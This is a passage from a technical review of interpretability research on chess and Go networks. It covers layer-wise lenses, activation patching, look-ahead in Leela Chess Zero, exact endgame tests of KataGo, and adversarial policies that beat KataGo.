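| Layer 12 | 1356 | 28.0% | 88.3% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 49.2% | 30.6% |
| Full network | 2268 | 87.5% | 5.8% |

Strength rises quickly at first, hardly at all between layers 6 and 10, and then by almost 1,200 points in the last four layers. The final layer adds about 600 of those points. When the researchers ran the layers as bots on the chess site Lichess, the ratings rose across layers in much the same way, though the bots could only play other bots.

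The ranking of moves approaches its final order even later. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of moves in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. On 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the $\tau$ between a layer's ranking and the final ranking was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12. So in both networks, the policy as a whole resembles the final one only in about the last quarter of the layers.

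The top move changes across layers differently in the two puzzles. In the solved one, the knight sacrifice is the top move at layer 6, falls behind a queen check at layers 9 and 10 and a rook move at layer 12, and is clearly the top move in the final output. In the other, taking on f1 with the queen wins by force. It is the top move from layer 0 to layer 13, but the full network ranks retreating the queen to c8 higher, which loses.

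In the second puzzle, a preference for captures would be enough to explain the winning move's early lead. At layer 0, four queen captures, including the winning move, share 98% of the probability. By layer 12, the other three captures have only 6% between them, so the network clearly distinguishes the winning one.

### Puzzles the network solves and then loses

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, which an intermediate layer solves but the full network does not. They also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela Chess Zero networks of different sizes. The results of a steering experiment described below imply that only about 450 puzzles in a general set of 10,000 are forgotten. The network solves 88.6% of that set.

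Most solutions disappear very late. The correct move ranks first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after layer 13, and in 63.4% after the attention sublayer of the last layer. After the final feed-forward sublayer, the share is zero by definition, because the researchers selected puzzles that the full network fails. Any final step would look harmful on such a selection, so the figures show where the solutions are lost but not that the last step is generally harmful. The last layer as a whole greatly improves play overall.

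The intermediate layers may have found these moves by luck, as layer 0 seems to have done with the capture on f1. To test this, the researchers used an attention head in layer 12 that Jenner and colleagues had linked to looking ahead. It carries information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and had the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting this connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they cut the most active other connection in the same head. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because the information can also take other routes. They make luck an unlikely explanation for a good part of the forgotten puzzles, but they don't prove that the network calculated the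 solution in all of them.

When the value head evaluates the position after the correct move, it favors that move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. In the example with the queen, it estimates a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and a 0.3% chance after the retreat to c8. This fits the earlier finding that a Leela Chess Zero network solves more puzzles when it tries every move and compares the values than when it follows its policy.

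Still, the two heads don't contradict each other about the same position. Before the move, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6% in the forgotten puzzles, against 63.0% in the solved ones. It recognises the win only one move later, when the average rises to 75.6%. Its low estimate at the start is also what one would expect from the policy. The value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how often the policy plays each move:

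$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, seen from the same player's side. For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. More than half of it comes from the correct move, which still has an average probability of 16.9%.

### Did training ask for the wrong move?

The policy head learns to predict how often a search visits each move. If the search neglected the winning moves, training would have rewarded the last layer for neglecting them too. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had generated the network's training data. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

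Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network toward the correct move. Measured by the training loss, the policy after layer 13 was closer to the search's result than the final policy was in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. The forgotten positions most likely never came up in training, so the last layer seems to have learned a behavior that works on typical positions but fails on these.

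Search corrects most of the failures in actual play. With a budget of eight positions, the engine finds 53.7% of the forgotten solutions, and with 2,048 it finds 99.1%. If it takes its policy from layer 13 instead, it finds 75.3% and 99.3%. The override slows the search but rarely stops it from finding the move.

### Steering against caution

What kind of habit could this be? In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. For each layer's policy $\pi$ they calculated how much a concept $c$, such as king safety in Stockfish 8's evaluation, changes on average with the next move:

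$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

Early and middle layers put more weight on moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. Later layers shift towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then changed the activations to counteract this shift. The gradient of $\Delta c$ gives the direction that most increases the network's preference for a concept. Averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary games and scaled to length 1, it gives a vector $v$, which they added to every square:

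$$h \to h + \alpha\,n\,v$$

where $n$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer and $\alpha$ now sets the strength. The best setting was $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13, for the concept of reducing the opponent's threats. It solved 519 more of the 10,000 general puzzles and lost 129. On the forgotten puzzles, which had played no part in choosing the setting, it recovered 71.7% after the removal of 53 that were also in the general set.

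This is strong evidence that the override depends on something near this direction, especially since random directions helped much less, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents safety. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore lost solutions. And because nearly all the solutions are forcing moves, any push towards captures and checks might help. Across 31 concepts, the researchers found that steering does tend to work better with concepts that identify such moves. But reducing the opponent's threats exceeded the result predicted by this trend by more than any other concept did.

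Steering as early as layer 2 was almost as effective, raising the share of solved puzzles to 92.1%. Under the lens, the correct move's probability in the recovered puzzles hardly changed in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer, so early steering seems to work mainly by weakening the override.

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely how the network implements the preference for safety. They ran the causal experiments on only one network, and Stockfish's concepts are stand-ins based on looking just one move ahead. They also can't tell whether the override comes from chess, from normalising after each addition or from something more general, because no Leela Chess Zero network with the other normalisation arrangement exists for comparison.

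### How a lens can mislead

The policy head was trained on the last layer's output, and its fixed normalization can distort the result when it is applied to an earlier layer. In Leela Zero, the head subtracts a mean $m$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$ before its ReLU. Suppose $m$ is 4 and $\sigma$ is 2, and three moves have sums of 10, 6 and 4 in the last layer. The head turns these into 3, 1 and 0. If an earlier layer holds the same pattern at a third of the size, all three sums are below 4 and the ReLU sets them to zero. The lens then shows no preference among the moves, even though the earlier layer ranks them in the same order as the last layer.

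A possible example from the chess results is the lost puzzle, where the lens at the input gives a 41% probability to moving a rook to d2, before any squares have exchanged information. That may reflect the head's biases more than a preference in the network. Playing strength is a useful check, because a policy made up mostly of such errors would play badly. The policy at the input plays very badly, but by layer 10 it is more than 700 Elo points stronger.

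One could instead train a translator for each layer. The tuned lens, a method from work on language models, learns a matrix $T_k$ and a bias $t_k$ that convert a layer's activations into the last layer's format:

$$\ell^{(k)} = \mathrm{Head}\big(T_k h^{(k)} + t_k\big)$$

Training makes the translator's output as close as possible to the network's final output. This corrects differences in scale and format, but as Sandmann and colleagues point out, it also penalises the disagreement that defines a forgotten puzzle. For example, an intermediate layer might favour a sacrifice in 100 positions, and the last layer might replace it with a quiet move in 80 of them. A translator that lowers the score of every sacrifice could match the final move in those 80 positions, while a faithful one would match it in only 20. Training would favour the first translator, whose output would suggest that the intermediate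 layer never favoured the sacrifice.

A more flexible translator can hide more of the disagreement between an earlier layer and the final output. Du's scaling factor for channel 166 is also fitted to the final policy, but it is a single positive number per layer, so unlike a full matrix, it can't change which point ranks highest. Training the translator on search results instead would remove the bias towards the final output, but the translator would then be a probe and might find moves that the layer itself had not computed.

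## Testing a reading by changing activations

A probe or a lens shows what information one can extract from a layer, but not whether the network uses it. Changing the activations can test this. If a channel matters to a decision, overwriting it should change that decision.

Activation patching tests a reading using two inputs that differ in one respect. The experimenter runs the network on the first input and saves its activations, then runs it on the second input, replaces some of the activations with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers compute the output as usual. The choice of inputs determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark.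 Components that only register an English sentence about a place have similar activations for both prompts, so patching them changes little.

The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Suppose two channels both mark a threat, and either is enough to make the network respond. Removing only one of them in a position with the threat has no effect, so both seem irrelevant, but copying one into a position without the threat produces the full response. If the response requires both channels, removing either one stops it, and copying in only one does nothing.

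Some language models also have backup components that become active when researchers disable the usual components. In a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the original component seemed only about 30% as important as it was.

### Zero, mean or resampling ablation

Zero ablation sets activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs, and resampling ablation sets them to their values on another input. These methods can give different results. In an invented example, suppose the score of a move is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)+y$, where $x$ and $y$ are channels. Channel $x$ is 6 on boards without a certain danger and 2 on boards with it, while $y$ is always 5. On a board without the danger, the score is 8.

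| Replacement | Score after replacing $x$ | Score after replacing $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 3 |
| Mean (4 for $x$, 5 for $y$) | 6 | 8 |
| Value from a board with the danger | 5 | 8 |

Zero ablation makes $y$ look more important than $x$, although $y$ contains no information about the position. Mean ablation avoids this error, but it sets $x$ to 4, a value $x$ never has in the real network, and underestimates its effect. Resampling gives the right answer for both channels. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend resampling because it isolates the difference between two inputs and tends to keep the activations closer to normal. Du also preferred it in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*.

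### Measuring the effect on a ladder

Du used patching to study how Leela Zero judges ladders. A ladder starts when the attacker leaves a group with only one liberty. The defender adds a stone to escape, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats in a zigzag across the board until the stones reach the edge, where the defender loses the group. A defending stone on the path, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape. To judge the first move, the network therefore has to account for a stone that may be far away.

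Du generated 50 pairs of boards, each pair having one board with a breaker and one without, and varied the positions of the ladder and the breaker. Black was always the attacker and had the next move. The ladders ran from the upper right to the lower left and had one of two starting lengths, because the network performed much worse on shorter and longer ones. The average log probability of continuing the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, corresponding to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%.

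Du then patched activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it, and measured the effect as

$$E = \frac{\log P_{\text{patched}} - \log P_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log P_{\text{breaker}} - \log P_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch changes nothing, and an effect of 100% means that the network treats the ladder as if the breaker were there. If a patch lowers the log probability to −2.15, for example, the effect is

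$$\frac{-2.15+0.925}{-3.375+0.925} = \frac{-1.225}{-2.45} = 50\%$$

The same patch lowers the probability from 39.7% to 11.6%, which is 77% of the way to 3.4%. So a measure based on probabilities would make the patch look much more important.

### Why logits are often better than probabilities

Logits are sums of contributions, but the softmax that converts them to probabilities compresses differences near 0% and 100%. If a component lowers a move's probability from 1% to 0.1%, the probability changes by less than one percentage point, but the logit falls by about 2.3. This is one reason why, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), measuring probability can miss components that suppress the correct answer.

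A move's probability also depends on the logits of all the other moves, so a patch can raise it just by lowering those logits. Measuring the move's own logit avoids this, but that logit changes when a patch adds the same amount to every logit, even though the policy stays the same. The review generally recommends measuring the difference between two logits, which cancels out any amount added to both.

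The choice of metric can change the conclusions. In experiments on the language model GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probability gave more weight to the last token of a sentence's subject than the logit difference did. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures the fraction by which a patch reduces the logit difference, similar to Du's formula, and prefers this to counting changed answers. Patches that reduce the difference by 95% and 105% are almost equally strong, but only the second changes the answer.

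### Channel 118

Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%. The next largest effect was 15.7%, from channel 244. On the average board without a breaker, an effect of 79.9% lowers the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The patch changes only 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers.

The signal appears almost as early as possible. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker must pass through at least four blocks to reach the ladder move. By layer 4, channel 118 already differs strongly between the boards with and without the breaker.

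To find out how this early signal reaches the policy head, Du used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. Leela Zero's final activations are a sum of the blocks' contributions, so one can replace a single block's contribution in that sum alone. If $x$ marks the activations on the board without a breaker and $y$ those on the board with one, the policy head receives

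$$\hat x^{(40)} = x^{(40)} - \tilde f_j\big(x^{(j)}\big) + \tilde f_j\big(y^{(j)}\big)$$

while every later block still works with its original input. This measures the direct effect of block $j$.

Blocks before layer 10 had almost no direct effect on the ladder move, and the effect generally grew towards the end of the network. Channel 118 must therefore act through later blocks rather than directly through the policy head. Some late blocks instead made the network less confident in the ladder move when there was no breaker. Du suggests that they may prevent overconfidence but leaves this open.

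Du also traced the signal backwards and found that 154 of the 1,024 layer-channel pairs in layers 0 to 3 (15%) help to form it: 41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3. But the circuit they form recovers only 31.5% of the ladder effect, while patching channel 118 itself recovers 79.9%. So the network spreads the calculation over many channels and concentrates the result in one.

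A reader pointed out in a comment on Du's post that even a component with an effect of 100% need not be the only relevant one. Some components can push the output in the opposite direction, so the positive effects of the others can add up to more than 100%. Although channel 118 has an effect of 79.9%, the positive effects of the other channels could therefore total more than 20.1%.

### Channels that look meaningful

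Du found a few channels whose activations seemed to play out the ladder move by move. The pictures alone could easily have been taken as strong evidence of search inside the network, but testing showed that these channels had no causal role in the ladder decision.

Channel 118 does have a causal role, but as what Du calls a breaker indicator, not as a ladder detector. When Du removed the ladder by moving one of the black stones, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 barely changed. Another part of the network must therefore recognise the ladder and determine whether the indicator matters.

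Even "breaker indicator" may be too specific. If the two boards in a pair differ only in the breaking stone, patching will find any channel that responds to that stone, for whatever reason. One could test this by comparing a board that has the extra stone on the ladder's path with one that has it just beside the path. A true breaker indicator should respond differently to the two.

Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics rather than internal search, because it judges them so early. The experiment supports this conclusion for simple ladders in one direction. The other three directions seem to have their own similar indicators.

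Patching could also test Du's reading of the pass move more directly than comparing four equivalent boards does. The test would copy only the top row of activations from a position where passing is best into one where it isn't, then measure the pass logit. If the row is copied after the last block, the result follows from the head's weights, so it would be more informative to copy the row after an earlier block and let the rest of the trunk run. If copying the top row after block 30 raises the pass logit much more than copying any other edge does, the top row already contains information about passing at that point, and the rest of the network uses it.

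### Looking ahead in chess

Chess puzzles are a harder test of whether a network works out future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that a Leela Chess Zero transformer solved but a much smaller network found difficult. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that each puzzle had one clear continuation.

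For each puzzle, they made a few hundred corrupted positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept a corruption only if it lowered the large network's probability for the correct move below 10% while hardly changing the small network's probability for that move. From those, they chose the one that changed the small network's policy the least. This selects subtle changes that alter the best move for reasons the small network does not detect.

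Jenner and colleagues then patched activations from the corrupted position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the correct move. The changed square mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in late layers. In between, the square where the player's next move would land became important. They call this next move the third move because they count the opponent's reply. Patching its square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

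L12H12, an attention head in layer 12, carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single number that controls this connection. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 connections in L12H12 together had a much smaller effect. Patching L12H12 also lowered the value head's winning chances, so the policy and value heads both use its information.

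Other attention heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece. For example, 22 heads connect squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles with a longer solution, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square it would move to. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what the piece could do from its new square.

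Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square $t_3$ when given the first move's target square $t_1$. With $h_y$ for the activations at square $y$ and leaving out a bias, it computes

$$P(t_3=y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big((U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1})\big)$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The form imitates the way an attention head compares two squares. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised network. Because the smaller network performs badly on these puzzles, a probe on its activations would be a stricter baseline. It would show how much of the 92% comes from general chess knowledge, such as which squares near the king are worth attacking.

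### Is this search?

Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not that it compares several lines of play, which they would call search. In the LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. (2024) objected that the network could simply have learned patterns that span several moves. To recognise such a pattern, the network would have to check that a piece can reach a certain square later, so that square would also matter in a patching experiment.

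To distinguish the two explanations, p.b. tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. It found the first move in just over half of them. If it were calculating the checkmates, it should solve longer ones less often and predict a high chance of winning when it finds one. Instead, it solved the longer ones more often, and its predicted winning chances averaged only about 40% in the checkmate problems it solved, compared with 30% in those it didn't.

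Jenner replied that these problems were probably so hard that the network often found the first move by luck, without computing the solution. The original study had used the smaller network to exclude puzzles with an obvious first move. Jenner expected the patching effects to be weaker on the composed problems and thought it plausible that only a small part of the network's playing strength comes from looking ahead.

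The two positions are largely compatible. The patching results show that the network uses information about specific future moves, and the composed problems show that it often finds a winning move without recognising the win. p.b. also accepted that the network could combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead. The main remaining disagreement is whether the look-ahead is a general procedure that works in unfamiliar positions. Even when the network finds the right continuation, its last layers sometimes override it.

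### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Probes predicted the square of the seventh move better than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low. Cruz suggests that seven moves is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

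The importance of a future move depended on how it related to the moves before it. Patching its square had the strongest effect when the opponent had captured the piece the player last moved and the player then moved to a different square. The effect was weaker when all three moves landed on different squares, and weakest when the player moved to the square the opponent had just occupied. This order was similar for the third, fifth and seventh moves, and L12H12 seemed to carry information from the fifth move's square as well. The network therefore seems to apply the same mechanism at different points in a line.

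Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of around a half. Patching the square of a later move in one line often increased the odds of the first move in the other line. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines.

The patching result is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. If moves A and B share nearly all the probability, the log odds of A are approximately $\ell_A-\ell_B$, so anything that lowers B's logit raises A's log odds by about the same amount. This would happen even if the network evaluated the moves separately and only the softmax combined their logits. Measuring each logit on its own would show whether patching one line changes the score of the other. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

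### Tracing features through a chess transformer

Patching a square or a head changes many kinds of information at once. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, divided the computation of Leela Chess Zero's BT4 network into smaller features. For each feed-forward sublayer, they trained a transcoder, which approximates the sublayer's output $y$ from its input $x$ using only a few active features:

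$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x+b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z+b_D$$

Top-$K$ keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A similar method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces the attention sublayers with features that each carry one number between squares.

In chess, a feature's supposed meaning can be written as a rule and checked with a program. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active.

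| Proposed meaning | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Square covered by an opposing rook along its rank | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Possible queen exchange | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Target square of the network's top move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Predicted value above 0.8 (any square) | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
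| Predicted value below −0.8 (any square) | 14 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Low recall can mean that a feature covers only some cases of a broader rule. The features for tactics are less precise than those for pieces, so their names are only approximate. The two value features represent a quantity that doesn't belong to any single square. According to their rules, they should be active on the whole board at once, whereas Leela Zero's value head relies on differences between neighbouring points.

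In one position that Lin and colleagues studied in detail, White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. A bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Cutting the connections that carry this information from d3 to h7 in three attention features lowered the move's probability to 23.4%. Black's rook does not defend h7, but copying the feature for rook coverage onto that square lowered the probability to 9.3%. Both results fit the proposed meanings of the features.

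A stronger intervention on the three bishop features lowered the probability to 0.7%. It subtracted twice each feature's contribution, which reversed each signal instead of removing it. The result therefore shows that the network is sensitive to these directions, but not that they normally provide nearly all of its support for the move.

Removing White's pawn on g2 raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7%. Zeroing the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. The results table also shows why it helps to look at logits.

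| Move | Logit with the pawn | Logit without the pawn | Probability with the pawn | Probability without the pawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 2.04 | 3.59 | 28.8% | 91.7% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −2.29 | 35.8% | 0.26% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −1.42 | 26.1% | 0.61% |

The checkmate's logit rises by 1.55, while the logits of its two rival moves fall by 4.55 and 3.37. If only the rivals' logits had changed, the checkmate's probability would still have risen to about 74%. So the pawn mainly affects the rival moves, which one couldn't tell just from the checkmate's probability rising to 91.7%.

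Lin and colleagues attribute the network's hesitation to an overemphasis on defence, but their follow-up tests only weakly support this explanation. Strongly suppressing a feature for queen exchanges raised the probability of the checkmate by 3.6 percentage points, and copying a threat feature to g7 lowered that of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Most of the effect of removing the pawn remains unexplained.

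Across many positions, the features behind the network's top two moves overlapped little. On average, the two moves shared 7% of their combined features, compared with 0.17% for random sets. The overlap fell to 1.6% when the network clearly preferred one move. This suggests that the network largely evaluates candidate moves in parallel. Cruz's results fit this account and don't require the network to compare lines directly.

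### The same network at different playing strengths

A different experiment keeps both the weights and the board fixed and changes the stated strength of the player. Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human players, receives an Elo rating $k$ as an input, in the form of a mixture of two learned vectors:

$$e_k = \gamma\,e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

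The weight on the "weak" vector falls from 0.86 at a rating of 700 to 0.5 at 2500.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. For each removal, Litman recorded the absolute change in the logit of a single move. If $m_l$ is the total change from the heads in layer $l$, the average depth at which heads affect the move is

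$$\bar l = \frac{\sum_l l\,m_l}{\sum_l m_l}$$

The first experiments used forks, moves that attack the opponent's king and queen at once. As the stated rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The average depth rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces.

One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two later heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The network seems to rely more on later heads at higher ratings, while the early head's role stays the same.

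Using logits mattered here because a higher rating also changes how likely each move is. Litman found that the depth increased by about 0.2 to 0.3 layers even for blunders, which became less probable as the rating rose, so confidence in the move can't explain the whole effect. An absolute change in one logit can still include shifts that affect all moves equally, so repeating the analysis with logit differences would be a useful check.

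The rating determines which players Maia-3 imitates. The experiment therefore shows how one network changes its computation to imitate stronger players, not how a network becomes stronger through training. It also shows that a head that is important in one setting may not be important in another, even with the same weights and position.

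## Checking the heads against correct play

A patching experiment might correctly identify the activations that make a value head predict a win in a lost position. The policy and value heads learn from the program's own searches and games, not from answers known to be correct. If both sides misjudge a position in the same way, self-play may never expose the mistake. Finding such errors requires answers that don't depend on the network.

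In Go, the correct result is known for several kinds of position. After two passes, the scoring rule determines the winner exactly. For very small boards, programs can work out the result of perfect play. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) does this under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier board position, and checks of its solver on 28,033 positions from boards such as 5 by 6 and 4 by 7 found no mismatches. But KataGo's default training uses boards of 7 by 7 and larger, so its errors on these smaller boards would be weak evidence about its normal play. On full-size boards, the heads have to be checked on endgames that split into small independent areas, or on positions constructed to have a known result.

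### Endgames with exact solutions

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used 22 endgame problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each problem, most of the board already belongs to one player or the other. White moves first and, with perfect play on both sides, wins by half a point.

Their exact solver first finds the safe stones and territory, then analyses each remaining area separately. It compares moves by their incentive, which measures how much a move improves the position. A move whose incentive beats all others is optimal. When incentives can't be ranked, the solver searches the remaining candidates. Husna and Müller also used modified versions of the problems, which separate the areas more clearly without changing their values. Playing out nine of these perfectly gave 126 positions, and simplified versions of another problem gave 371.

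The test compared two KataGo networks about 6,400 Elo points apart, a weak one with 6 blocks and a strong one with 18. Any optimal move counted as correct, and the table gives the average success rate over five runs.

| Positions | Weak, no search | Strong, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
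| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| 371 from the simplified problem | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The strong network's policy head chose a losing move in about 42% of the original problems. The last two sets are much easier, since many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two.

More search did not reliably help. With up to 102,400 visits, the weak network reached about 60% on the hard problems. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one modified problem, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Its estimated win rates for the losing moves stayed high. In another problem, the estimates for all moves, including the only winning one, stayed below 40%, and after 25,600 visits almost all visits went to a losing move. Search gets little guidance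 from a value head that doesn't distinguish winning moves from losing ones.

Husna and Müller suggest measuring the error separately for winning and losing moves. One could combine the two into a single number. If $W$ is the set of winning moves, $L$ the set of losing moves and $\hat p(m)$ the estimated chance of winning after move $m$, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{m\in W}\hat p(m) - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{m\in L}\hat p(m)$$

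A perfect value head would score 1, and one that gives every move the same estimate would score 0, however high or low that estimate is. In the problem with a single winning move, $G$ can't be above 0.4.

The policy head also ranks winning moves poorly. In 345 positions from the simplified problem, one incentive beat all others. The strong network's top move won in all of them but had the best incentive in only 72.8%. Husna and Müller take this to mean that KataGo looks for any win. That fits its training, in which the value target is the same for any winning margin.

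In full games against the solver, the strong network with 500 visits kept the win in 90.8% of games that started from the perfect-game positions. This is lower than the 98.3% for single moves, but a game requires several correct moves in a row. Six independent decisions at 98.3% would preserve the win about 90% of the time. Half a point decides the result in these puzzles, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary games.

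### Passing too early

KataGo's errors about passing can be much larger than half a point. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a 40-block KataGo network that played without search. The opponent won 1,047 of 1,048 games, although human amateurs could beat it. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed too early in 247 and lost all 247. After its final move in each game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86.3 points.

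The difference comes from the scoring rule. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area counts for a player only if no opposing stones border it. Wu's modified rule for KataGo's self-play, which Wang and colleagues also used, first removes stones from areas that provably belong to the other player. It identifies these areas with Benson's algorithm, which finds groups that the opponent could not capture even if their owner passed on every turn. An area provably belongs to a player if only that player's groups of this kind border it and at most one of its points is not next to one of them.

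Suppose White surrounds 60 points, one of which holds a hopeless Black stone. If the area is provably safe, White gets all 60 points. If it isn't, the 59 empty points touch both colours and count for neither player, while Black gets one point for the stone. The score changes by 61 points, although human players would probably award the area to White in both cases.

Some people objected that the opponent had won on a technicality. Human players agree on which stones are dead before they count, and KataGo might have passed because its training or settings led it to follow that convention. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned off all the optional settings for human-like play. KataGo had also trained on this rule set more than on any other, though Wu estimated that it made up no more than 10% to 20% of the training data. The network receives the rule settings as input, so it had the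 information it needed to play correctly.

To test whether passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside its own provably safe territory. KataGo then won all 1,600 games against the same opponent. The value head's estimate of 99.5% was therefore about right for a KataGo that kept playing, but badly wrong for one that passed. The reply shows that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on, but the value head may still have been right about which side had the better position.

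Forbidding passes doesn't produce correct play either. In a *seki*, neither player can attack the other's stones without losing their own. Wang and colleagues give an example in which normal KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the restricted version has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5.

A pass probability is therefore meaningful only relative to a set of rules. Leela Zero trained under the unmodified Tromp-Taylor rules, so a high pass logit while hopeless stones remain on the board may be a mistake for Leela Zero but correct for KataGo. The exact score provides a simple test. If the opponent has just passed, passing wins if the player to move is ahead on the current board. KataGo receives komi as an input, so one can keep the stones fixed and change komi until passing wins or loses by half a point. The quantity to compare is

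$$\ell_{\text{pass}} - \ell_m$$

where $m$ is the best move on the board. If the difference hardly changes between the two settings, the pass logit mainly reflects how finished the board looks.

A little search removes most of the problem. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, the opponent's win rate fell to 15.3%. An opponent that accurately modelled KataGo's search still won 87.8% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16 visits.

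### Groups that form a loop

Search is much less effective against a second error. Wang and colleagues trained a new opponent against the version of KataGo with restricted passing, and the opponent learned to capture large groups of stones that form a closed loop. KataGo is far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move, but it lost 95.7% of 1,052 games at that setting. The restriction doesn't explain the losses, since the normal version lost 97.3% of its games at the same setting. With 10 million visits, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

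KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at over 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five harder positions from games against a stronger version of KataGo, even a billion visits did not help.

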